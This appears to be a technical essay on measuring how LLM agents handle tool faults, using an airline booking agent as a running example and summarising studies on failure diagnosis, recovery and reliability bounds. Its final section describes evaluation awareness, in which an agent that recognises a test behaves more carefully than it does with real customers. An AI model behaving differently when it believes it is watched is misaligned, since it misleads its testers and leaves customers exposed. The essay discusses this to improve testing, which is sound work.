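The ceiling introduces a further error, because it cuts off lucky results and keeps unlucky ones. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and the tester makes 100 independent runs in each condition. Without the ceiling, the ratio would average about 1, with a standard deviation of

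$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{2(1-p)}{pn}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 100}} \approx 0.047.$$

About half of the time the ratio comes out above 1, and the ceiling reduces it to 1. The average of the capped ratio is therefore about

$$1 - \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.98.$$

The tester should therefore expect a robustness score of 0.98 from a harmless perturbation. With 20 runs per condition, the expected score falls to about 0.96, and for an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time, it is about 0.9 even with 100 runs. Two agents that the perturbation doesn't affect can get different scores because one had fewer runs or a lower clean success rate.

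Leaving out the ceiling removes nearly all of this bias. It is better still to publish both success rates for each family, the number of tasks and runs behind them, and an interval for the difference. Readers can calculate a ratio from these figures, but they can't recover the success rates from a capped score of 1.

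## Finding out why a perturbed run failed

A higher failure rate shows that a perturbation does harm, but not what to fix. Suppose the tester adds a family of quiet faults to the booking agent's test, in which a tool reports a change that never happened. In one run, the injector blocks the call that reissues the ticket and returns the usual success message. The agent then tells the customer she is flying on Friday, but the booking system still shows a Thursday ticket and no charge, so the run fails. The tool works normally after the blocked call, so the agent could have looked up the booking, found the Thursday flight and reissued the ticket.

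The remedy might be a better model, a scaffold that checks the booking after every change, or a different reply from the tool. The tester can narrow this down in four steps:

1. Repeat the run with the same fault and count how often it fails in the same way.
2. Find the first step at which the agent went wrong.
3. Restart several runs from just before the fault, with and without it.
4. Remove parts of the fault until only those that raise the failure rate remain.

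All the numbers for the flight example are invented.

### Repeating the failure

Rerunning an agent rarely reproduces a whole failing trajectory. *Chronicle* (2026) lists several reasons: the model's output varies, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter how often a step runs. The tester therefore looks for the same kind of failure. The tester also takes the exact fault from the injector's log, because reusing the seed may not reproduce it.

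In 20 new runs with the fault, the agent wrongly confirms the Friday flight 12 times. None of the 20 clean runs ends with a false confirmation. In one other run with the fault, the agent books the wrong week, but it also does that in a clean run, so the tester doesn't count it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark of how well models diagnose other models' failures, used a quicker check. It kept a failure only if the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts. An agent that fails one run in ten would meet this condition only about 3% of the time. However, the check would also discard 78% of the failures that recur in three runs out of ten, which an airline would want to know about.

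### The first wrong step

The tester reads the trajectory alongside the injector's log and the booking system's records. The seventh call never reached the booking system and got a false reply, which isn't the agent's mistake. The agent's first mistake is the eighth call, which sends the confirmation without checking the booking. As in nearly all of the 30 failures in AgentPerturb's audit, the agent never mentions that anything might be wrong.

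Language models are much less reliable than people at finding this step. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) had models search trajectories for the step at which an agent first relied on a false value. A model given the trajectory, the tool descriptions and the task's rules identified the exact step in 34% of cases. Adding a description of the fault raised this to 49%, and a specialised diagnosis method with similar information reached 51%. When three people independently located the step, all three chose the same one in 84 of 86 cases.

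A high score on a benchmark of such diagnoses can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks. That guess would be right for the flight run too, but only because the confirmation happens to come last. When Canale and Soulis let a strong model change only the last step of a failed run, its repair score fell by 17.1 points.

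Even a correct label doesn't show that the step caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that a claim about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs an experiment in which the tester restores the agent's state partway through the run, changes only the history it sees, and lets it continue.

### Restarting with and without the fault

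For the flight run, the best restart point is just after the model writes the reissue call and before the injector acts on it. Every restarted run then has the same history, and the only planned difference is the reply.

Besides the booking, the tester has to restore the agent's text so far, the scaffold's memory, its count of retries and the simulated clock, because they all affect what happens next. The tester also has to restore the position of any random number generator, since a generator that restarts from the beginning will produce different numbers. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports one check in which restoring that position made all 24 cases agree with the live run. Canale and Soulis replay every recorded action in their simulated environment and continue only if each result is byte-for-byte identical.

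From the restored state, the tester runs the booking agent 20 times with the false reply and 20 times without it. Twelve of the runs with the false reply end in a false confirmation, compared with none of the runs without it, 19 of which succeed. If the agent had held a seat on the wrong flight before the fault, both groups would have failed about equally often, and the tester would have known to look at earlier steps.

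A restart can rescue a run by itself, so comparing the restarted runs only with the original failure would be a mistake. *MASIF* (2026) restarted failed runs of multi-agent systems with a suspect step either unchanged or corrected. In a test on maths problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded with the step unchanged, and correcting it brought no clear extra benefit. The correction did bring a clear extra benefit in four of the seven set-ups.

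The flight comparison shows that the false reply causes the false confirmations. To learn whether the agent could have prevented them, the tester restarts from just after the reply and changes the agent's next action. Canale and Soulis let the agent continue $k$ times after the new action and $k$ times after its original one, and score the change by

$$\frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{orig}}}{k},$$

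where $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{orig}}$ are the numbers of continuations that succeed. In the flight run, the original action sends the confirmation and the new one looks up the booking. If 17 of 20 runs succeed after the lookup and one of 20 after the original action, the score is 80 points.

Canale and Soulis used $k = 5$, so the success rate for a single failure can change only in steps of 20 points. They averaged over 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. These failures were unusually stable, because Canale and Soulis had removed any run that often succeeded after a plain restart. Each of 13 recent models read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The best score was 51.3 points, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

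An action can repair a run without correcting the original cause. In the flight run, the tool's false reply led to the failure, but a lookup rescues the run. The airline could therefore fix either the tool or the agent's habit of trusting it.

### Removing parts of the fault

A fault often has several parts, and some may be irrelevant to the failure. The false reply to the booking agent contains the word "success", a copy of the booking with the Friday flight, and a new ticket number, and it arrives 30 seconds late. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt developed for ordinary software, finds the parts needed to trigger the failure. The tester splits the input that triggers the failure into pieces, then tests each piece alone and the input without that piece. Whenever a smaller version still triggers the failure, the tester continues from that version. If none does, the tester tries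 smaller pieces. The search ends when removing any single part makes the failure disappear, though a smaller combination that triggers it may exist.

The method assumes that one test per version is enough. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted it to a lift controller and a mobile robot whose results vary between identical tests. They ran each version repeatedly, grouped the failures by type and compared the results statistically. For the booking agent, the tester could decide in advance to keep a smaller version if it produces at least half as many false confirmations as the full reply. The ticket stays the same in every version. A reply with none of the four parts only acknowledges the request.

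| Parts of the false reply | False confirmations in 40 restarted runs |
|---|---|
| All four | 24 |
| "Success" and the booking copy | 23 |
| Ticket number and delay | 3 |
| "Success" only | 9 |
| Booking copy only | 22 |
| None | 2 |

The search for the cause ends at the copy of the booking in the reply. The agent may be treating this copy as if it had looked up the booking itself. The tester can check this by having the scaffold fetch the real booking after every reissue. Removing the copy from the reply would probably not be enough, because "success" alone still seems to mislead the agent in some runs.

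If the tester had run each version only once, the search could easily have gone wrong. The booking copy alone would have produced no failure about 45% of the time, and the tester would then have rejected it. The word "success" would have produced a failure about 22% of the time, and the search could then have ended with the wrong part.

The table required 240 runs, though each covered only the last steps of the task. Valle and colleagues reduced the work by trying smaller versions quickly and repeating tests only where necessary. The booking agent's tester could similarly start with five runs per version and drop any version that doesn't fail in those runs. The final version then needs fresh runs, as does any result chosen from several.

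Valle and colleagues also found that the smaller inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because shrinking them had removed events that added random variation. It is not known whether this holds for language models, but a short trigger is easier to turn into a permanent test either way.

### Noticing, changing plan, recovering and repeating

Two agents can fail after the same fault for different reasons. One never notices that something is wrong, while the other notices but can't find a way around it. Better checks would help only the first agent.

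Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured four things separately:

- **Noticing:** the agent treats the tool's result as a problem.
- **Changing plan:** its next action differs from the one that failed.
- **Recovering:** the run ends in the same state as a clean run by the same model.
- **Repeating:** the agent calls the same tool at least three times in a row.

The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, travel bookings, share trading and other services. Kraishan tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier: one with extended reasoning and one without from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The three loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet fault returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.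 Each fault occurred at most once per run. Every model attempted each task twice under each fault and twice without one. The two Claude models repeated everything with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920 trials.

| Fault | Fired | Noticed | Same end state as a clean run | Same tool three times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | 0.01 |
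| Timeout | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the quiet ones, in which the tool returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials in which the tool had worked. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of wrong-value trials regardless of the value, the wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the rest.

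A language model judged whether the agent had noticed a problem. It was given one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but wasn't told whether there had been a fault. On 92 trials that Kraishan also labelled by hand, the model's labels matched Kraishan's 85.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. Kraishan dropped an earlier attempt to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, because its kappa was only 0.47. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counts as not noticing.

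Recovery is harder to interpret because two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with timeouts failed to match a clean run 40% of the time, but the real effect of timeouts could be zero, since clean runs differed from each other almost as often. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Smaller effects of the other faults could easily have gone undetected, since the 95% interval for the clean figure runs from 53% to 73%.

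Even the result for the missing tool has two possible explanations. Kraishan writes that calls after a fault behave normally, but also that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. If the tool stayed unavailable, the agent may have had no way to reach the usual end state in some tasks, and the 39.9% would partly reflect the tasks rather than the agent. The analysis also leaves out the 226 trials in which the fault never fired, so for the missing tool and the renamed parameter it covers only trials in which the agent chose to call the affected tool.

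Wrong values hardly changed the end states, but this doesn't show that the agents recovered from them. The fault altered what the agent read but not the stored data, so an agent that told the user a wrong balance would still count as having recovered.

Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a problem (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). This comparison is partly misleading, because wrong values were the hardest fault to notice but one of the easiest to recover from. Within the same type of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for the model.

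Models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Three pairs of models are too few for a general conclusion, and Qwen accounts for much of both differences. Agents that repeated a call were mostly trying to fix it, since they repeated exactly the same call three times in at most 1.8% of trials with a fault.

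The extra line in the prompt told the agent to check briefly whether each tool result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference, as the two Claude models noticed 59.6% of wrong values with the line and 60.6% without it.

### Whether the evidence arrived in time

The booking agent can be careless with a false reply in two ways. It can fail to look up the booking, or look it up, see the Thursday flight and still tell the customer that she is flying on Friday. He et al. designed *SSCBench* to distinguish these two failures. They record when the agent first sees evidence that contradicts the false value ($T_E$) and when it first uses the affected information in a message or tool call ($T_S$). The evidence arrives in time if $T_E < T_S$.

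A record counts as evidence against a false reply only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the reply, concerns the same booking and state, and contradicts the reply using only what the agent can know. He and colleagues also accepted a fault only after finding a permitted sequence of calls that would reveal the truth in time, so the agent always had a chance to discover it.

They ran five agents on 120 cases in the airline and shop simulations of τ-bench, for a total of 1,191 runs with faults. Each agent faced a fault only in tasks that it had first completed without one. In 30 of the cases, the fault was the one in the flight example: the tool reported a successful change to a reservation but left the reservation as it was. The first round of these cases produced 141 runs. The agents treated the false report as true in 101 of them:

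| When the contradicting evidence arrived | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 57 | 17 |
| After the first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

So although 44 of the 101 runs eventually contained the evidence, only 17 had it in time. A tester who concluded that the agent ignored the evidence in all 44 would be wrong about 27.

Models with the same reliance rate can also behave differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra relied on the false report in every run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read the reservation again, while GPT-5.6-Terra usually did so after using the report. GPT-5.6-Luna always checked in time and relied on the report only once.

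The table doesn't prove that earlier evidence would have saved the other runs, because the agents chose whether to look, and those that did may have been more careful in general. An agent that mentions the change before checking it will also repeat the false report almost by definition. A second experiment gives better evidence. He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. The number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and in none of those 18 did they reread it in time. Reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115. The researchers still caution that the experiment doesn't isolate the arrival of the evidence as the cause.

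Agents can also fail to use evidence that they have been shown. Another fault moved a return flight to an earlier date. The outbound flight in the same reply showed that this date was impossible, but the agents used it in all 149 runs.

The tester can fairly say that the booking agent disregarded contradicting evidence only if the agent had seen that evidence before writing to the customer. If the agent never looked, the tester can say that it failed to check, but whether that is a fault depends on what the airline expects. Programs routinely accept a success message from a payment service, so an airline that wants a second check has to put it in the agent's instructions or in the scaffold.

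The end of the run doesn't answer the question either. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end, but a correction doesn't undo anything the customer has done in the meantime. In 14 of the 17 runs with timely evidence, the agent still endorsed the report at the end.

### Recovery from faults fixed in advance

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that sets its faults in advance instead of drawing them at random. Each task specifies which tool fails and exactly what it returns, so every model gets the same false reply. With random faults, one agent might lose a tool that has a substitute while another loses one that doesn't. Zhu and colleagues also worked out all the valid ways to complete each task, which lets them count the unnecessary calls an agent makes while it recovers.

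A fault assigned to one tool never occurs if the agent takes a route that avoids that tool. ToolMaze therefore assigns some faults to a group of interchangeable tools, and the first one the agent calls fails. Choosing the faults gives the tester control, but the results cover only those faults. A tester can use both approaches, drawing faults at random to find failures and then holding one of those faults constant to investigate it.

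Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on 400 tasks with loud and quiet faults, which they call explicit and implicit. Each kind came in a transient and a permanent form. An agent recovers by retrying, switching to another tool or, when no route remains, giving up sensibly. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the agents that tools might fail and outlined what to do:

| | Explicit fault | Implicit fault |
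|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The recovery rate averages 37 points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, mainly because agents so rarely recover from explicit permanent faults that the rate has less room to fall.

The warning raised every model's overall score, by between 1.5 and 20.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under transient implicit faults rose from 6.8% to 43.3%, while MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. Kraishan's line had no such effect, perhaps because it asked for a check without warning of faults or explaining how to recover. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so only a direct comparison could show whether this is the reason. The restart method makes that comparison easy for the booking agent. The tester restores the state before the false reply, adds one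 version of the warning and counts the false confirmations.

### How the error reaches the model

An agent's response to a loud fault depends partly on how the scaffold presents the error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models the same errors in different forms. Retrying was the right response to a temporary error, but when the error appeared in the ordinary tool message, five of the first six models retried in at most 37% of cases. The same five retried almost every time when a note restated the error and the failed call was removed from the history.

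Replacing the failed call with the note made Llama models much less likely to stop after an error that no retry could fix. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary message but in only 2% with the replacement. It stopped every time when the failed call stayed and the note followed in a new user message. Stronger wording didn't help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which never stopped in 60 attempts even with "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 attempts when a new user message followed the failed call.

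Woo and colleagues then built this form into the software that runs the models. On explicit faults in ToolMaze, this change raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. Some of these passes mean only that the agent stopped when it should have. On Kraishan's tasks, the change made no measurable difference. All the experiments used deterministic output, so the results may not apply to an agent running at temperature 1.0.

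A failed retry may therefore be the fault of the scaffold rather than the model. Restarting from the same error in two formats would show which is at fault. This test can't help with the false success message, because there is no error to reformat. Changing the format can also do harm, since the note after a temporary error says that a retry should succeed. Woo and colleagues warn that retrying is safe only for calls that have no side effects or that a service can recognise as repeats.

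### Actions with an uncertain outcome

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested what an agent's runtime, the software that executes its tool calls, can do when a call is interrupted and nobody knows whether it took effect. A service is idempotent if it carries out a repeated request only once, usually because both copies have the same identifier. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of the runtime and kept separate records of what really happened. Because the responses were recorded, the experiment tested the runtime's safeguards, not how a live model would react.

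After crashes and repeated deliveries, the simple versions carried out the same action more than once in 117 of 200 cases. The full version, which used identifiers, a permanent log of actions and a check with the service after a failure, never did. In a later test with lost or delayed replies, the simple versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 cases and the full version in none. The simple versions avoided a repeat in the other 34 cases because the action required the record to be in a certain state, which the first attempt had already changed. A reissue tool that accepts only a Thursday ticket would protect the booking agent's customer from a double charge in the same way.

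When Xu switched off only the check with the service, no action took effect twice, but all 100 cases that crashed after the action had taken effect remained unresolved because the runtime couldn't determine what had happened. A booking agent would not charge the customer twice, but it couldn't tell her whether she had a Friday ticket.

After a payment timeout, the tester should therefore record whether the payment took effect more than once and whether anything in the run established that it took effect at all. A duplicate charge points to a missing identifier or a service that ignores identifiers. An unresolved payment points to a missing lookup, which either the scaffold or the agent could make. The same lookup would also reveal the Thursday ticket if the service itself reported a false success, though none of Xu's faults made it do so.

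## What passing or failing the tests can show

Suppose the tester discards the payment reply in 300 independent runs, and the booking agent never charges the customer twice. The true rate of double charges after a lost reply could still be above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

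$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 runs produce no double charge, the tester can put the rate of double charges below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a double charge. One double charge in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would need 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

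Suppose one payment in 1,000 loses its reply in live service. The 300 forced runs then suggest that this causes a double charge in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 flight changes. If one payment in 100 loses its reply, the bound rises to about 1 in 10,000.

### A bound for one mix of faults

The calculation applies only to the distribution of conditions in the test. If the tester spreads 300 timeouts evenly over the eight stages and the agent handles all of them, the 1% bound applies to timeouts spread the same way. Only about 37 of those runs had a timeout at payment, so the bound is about 8% when only the payment service is down.

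Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about ordinary programs. The test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs in use, and the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. If the airline took its fault mix from bug reports, which over-represent lasting faults, the resulting bound would not apply to the airline's own conditions.

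Finding no difference in a small sample also does not show that there is none. *Alpha* (2026) compares a language model with a scripted planner in robot manipulation tasks. In 60 matched pairs of runs, some with physical faults, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the same 27. The paper concludes that the model has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under such disturbances. But no disagreements in 60 pairs is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 5%. The model could do worse than the script only in the 33 pairs where the script succeeded, and no failures in 33 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

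### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Aircraft engineers have also faced this problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a failure probability of only $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about $10^{10}$ hours between failures on average. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

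The requirement may sound excessive, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that even $10^{-9}$ failures per hour leaves a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one in 30 years. They also work out what a period without failures says about the future. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of

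$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of running for another $t$ hours without one. For $t = t_0$, this is one half. After 300 lost replies without a double charge, the odds are therefore about even that the next 300 will include one. An airline that handles 10,000 changes a day and loses one reply in 1,000 would get through 300 in a month.

Fixing each failure and extrapolating the improvement brings diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini show for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and each repair helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the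 faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli fitted a similar trend to another program. After programmers removed six bugs, it failed on about one input in 1,300. To reach the aircraft requirement, they would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

A booking agent doesn't need to be as reliable as flight controls, and simulated runs are fairly cheap. At a hypothetical price of €0.10 per run, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 would cost €3,000, and bounding it at 1 in a million would cost €300,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can afford to collect. As computers have made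 simulated testing cheaper, other doubts have become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

If the check on the booking agent detects only 70% of double charges, 300 runs without a detected one put the true rate below about 1.4%, not 1%. A faulty injector is a worse problem because more runs may not reveal it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the injector blocks the payment call when it should let the call through and discard the reply. A retry after a blocked call can't charge the customer twice, so every run would pass, and a million more runs would not reduce the 5% doubt. Checking the booking system's list of charges would take a few minutes and settle whether the injector works correctly.

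For double charges in particular, a payment service that recognises repeated requests gives better protection than any number of test runs.

### Combinations

If a bridge or an engine passes a severe test, that is good evidence that it will hold under a milder load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to software, where failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

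Agents can behave in the same uneven way. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varied one disturbance at a time for agents navigating a map. GPT-5.2 was almost perfect when the environment moved it elsewhere every ten steps, but did worse at some intermediate frequencies, perhaps because a move can reveal new parts of the map or ruin a plan. A tester who compared only frequent moves with no moves would have missed this drop.

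The number of combinations soon exceeds any budget. If each of 12 families can occur at each of the booking agent's eight stages, there are 96 single perturbations and

$$\frac{96 \times 95}{2} = 4{,}560$$

pairs. There are 142,880 sets of three. With 20 runs each, the single perturbations take 1,920 runs and the pairs 91,200. Putting every pair below a 1% failure rate would take about 1.4 million runs, and each family also contains many variants.

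So the tester has to select, and each way of selecting depends on an assumption. Testing only single perturbations assumes that they don't interact. Kraishan injects one perturbation at a time, as do Xu and colleagues, who leave combinations to future work. This is a sensible way to measure each family, but a pass is little evidence of how an agent will handle two faults in the same run. If the booking agent looks up the booking after a lost payment reply, it will pass the test for that fault, and it may also pass a test in which a lookup fails at some other point. But if the lookup fails right after the payment reply is lost, the agent can't use it to find out whether the customer has paid.

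Testing randomly drawn pairs lets the tester estimate the average failure rate over all pairs. If the tester runs 300 different pairs once each and sees no failures, that rate is probably below 1%. But about 44 of the 4,560 pairs could still fail every time. If exactly one pair does, the chance that it is among the 300 is 6.6%.

Software testers often reduce the number of runs they need by testing several conditions in each one. A run with a perturbation at every stage contains 28 pairs, so covering all 4,032 pairs of perturbations at different stages takes at least 144 runs. This approach, called pairwise testing, assumes that no failure needs more than two conditions and that a single run is enough to reveal it. The second assumption fits agents poorly, because a pair that causes a failure half the time has a 50% chance of going unnoticed in a single run. The agent may also fail at the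 second stage and never reach the other six, or use up its 20 steps on recovery.

For a small budget, it probably makes more sense to choose pairs of faults by how the agent recovers. The tester reads the runs with single faults, finds the step that let the agent recover in each one, and breaks that step too. This gives perhaps a dozen pairs, including the lost reply with the failed lookup. This method depends on the tester correctly identifying how the agent recovers, and it will miss interactions that nobody thought of.

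Huo and colleagues note that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for what counts as adequate, and that practitioners rely on project-specific judgements, such as covering known edge cases or setting an acceptable failure rate.

### Searching for failures

Random drawing uses most of its runs on conditions that the agent handles well, whereas guided search uses earlier results to decide what to try next. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how many runs guided search can save. It tested trained agents that predate language-model agents. One drove a simulated racing car, and another had to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. The typical humanoid agent fell in only one of about 110,000 random starts.

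To guide the search, Uesato and colleagues trained a network on failures from early in the agents' training to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. Agents fail much more often at that stage, and often in ways related to their later failures. The search drew a batch of random starts, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. It found a first failure after a median of 33 runs for the humanoid and five for the car, compared with 110,000 and 1,000 for random starts.

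Testers of language models rarely have failures from earlier stages of training to guide their search, so they need another signal. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues used adaptive stress testing, which treats choosing perturbations as a game against the system under test. They froze a simulated highway scene and asked a model for the next driving action. Each move hides a sensor, adds noise, shuffles the details in the prompt or changes its style, giving 240 possible settings. The model answers five times at each new setting, and the move earns points if the answers disagree more than they did at the previous setting. A tree search then runs more trials on sequences of moves that have scored well.

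The three models they searched were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, trees covered nearly all the settings, and the model gave more than two different answers in 45% of them. When trees were limited to about 60 settings, it did so in 43% to 45% of those. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the smaller trees search efficiently. However, about 45% would also be expected among 60 settings picked at random, so this comparison doesn't show that the guidance helped. Guidance may also be of little use with only 240 settings, because collecting five answers for every setting takes just 1,200 answers per scene. By contrast, five runs for each of the booking agent's 4,560 pairs would take 22,800 runs of a whole task.

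*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also known as TAI3, searches for wordings that lead an agent to misuse a tool. It divides the possible values of each tool argument into classes, such as valid, impossible and missing dates. It writes one simple request for each class and rewords it repeatedly, using a second prompt to a language model to check that the meaning stays the same. A small model then estimates how hard it is to recover the intended action from each rewording, and INTENTEST tries the hardest ones on the agent first. It also stores the kinds of rewording that have worked, such as splitting an amount into two parts that the agent has to add up.

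Feng and colleagues tested this on 80 tool functions with agents based on models from 2025 or earlier. They measured the share of classes in which the testing tool found at least one error within five attempts. In all 45 comparisons, it found errors in more classes than a simpler method that kept revising its own requests, by 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points. Ranking 15 candidates and running the top five also found more errors than running five at random. This comparison is more useful for a tester choosing between random drawing and search.

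### From search results back to a rate

The number of failures a search finds is almost no guide to how often users will meet them. Uesato and colleagues' search found a failure in the car after about five runs, which suggests a failure rate of 20%, but the true rate was about 0.1%. Feng and colleagues count the classes with at least one error, which inflates the figure in another way. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, their tool exposed an error in 61% of the classes for valid requests in finance. An agent that failed 17% of the time in every class would produce the same result, because it would have five chances to fail in each.

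The number of failures doesn't show how many different bugs the agent has. Uesato and colleagues prove that the fastest way to find a failure is to run the agent repeatedly in the single condition where it fails most often, so 50 failures found this way could all come from the same bug.

Reweighting can sometimes recover the true rate. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in live service and $q(x)$ the probability that the search chooses it. Each result then gets the weight $W = p(x)/q(x)$, and the estimated failure rate over $n$ runs is

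$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t\, C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Conditions that the search favours count for less, and those it neglects count for more.

Suppose that 5% of live timeouts affect the payment and 95% affect other calls, but the search puts 80% of its runs at payment. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
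|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout at payment | 160 | 32 | 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625 | 2.00 |
| Timeout elsewhere | 40 | 1 | 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Total | 200 | 33 | | 6.75 |

The raw failure rate is 16.5%, and the reweighted one is $6.75/200 \approx 3.4\%$. The reweighted estimate is fragile because, as the table shows, one failure outside the payment stage accounts for 70% of it. If that run had succeeded, the estimate would have been 1%.

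Reweighting can't correct the estimate when the search never tries a condition in which the agent can fail. If all 200 runs had gone to payment, the estimate would be about 1% however badly the agent handled timeouts elsewhere, because there would be no runs with those timeouts to reweight. A search that always follows the most promising branch has this problem. Uesato and colleagues avoid it by giving every condition some chance of being tried. They also show that in the best search, a condition in which the agent fails 100 times as often as in another gets only ten times as many runs, relative to how common it is.

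The predictor can still be wrong. If the final agent fails in ways that the earlier versions never did, the search will rarely sample the conditions that cause those failures, and the estimate will depend on a few runs with very large weights. A simple protection is to draw one run in five directly from the live mix of conditions, which keeps any weight from exceeding five.

The tester also needs to know both probabilities, $p$ and $q$. These can be worked out for a timeout at one of eight stages, but not for a sentence that a language model has reworded several times. The practical solution is to keep two sets of runs, one chosen at random to estimate the failure rate and one produced by a search for bugs, and to report them separately.

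### Agents that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in service. But an agent may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. A simulated booking system offers plenty of signs, such as a customer named Jane Doe, a database with only three flights, or a fault that occurs at a suspiciously convenient moment. The injector can also leave signs. When a tool's real result was empty, Kraishan's quiet fault had nothing to corrupt and returned placeholder text. This happened in only 2 of 374 trials, but an injector that did it often would be easy to spot.

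It is hard to say how often agents recognise a fault test, or whether they then act differently. ToolMaze gives better evidence of how much recognising a test could matter. Its warning about faulty tools helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Some of the benefit probably came from the advice in the warning, but an agent that works out for itself that the tools are unreliable might get part of that benefit too.

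More runs don't correct such a bias. Suppose that the booking agent recognises half of its perturbed runs as tests and succeeds in 95% of those, but in only 60% of the others. The tester measures a success rate of 77.5%, while customers get 60%. The bias can distort a bound on rare failures even more. If the agent recognises 90% of the runs and is always careful when it does, only about 30 of 300 runs without a double charge are evidence of how it behaves with customers. The upper bound on the rate of double charges is then almost 10% instead of 1%. An agent may also be less careful when it thinks no real money is involved, which would bias the results the other way.

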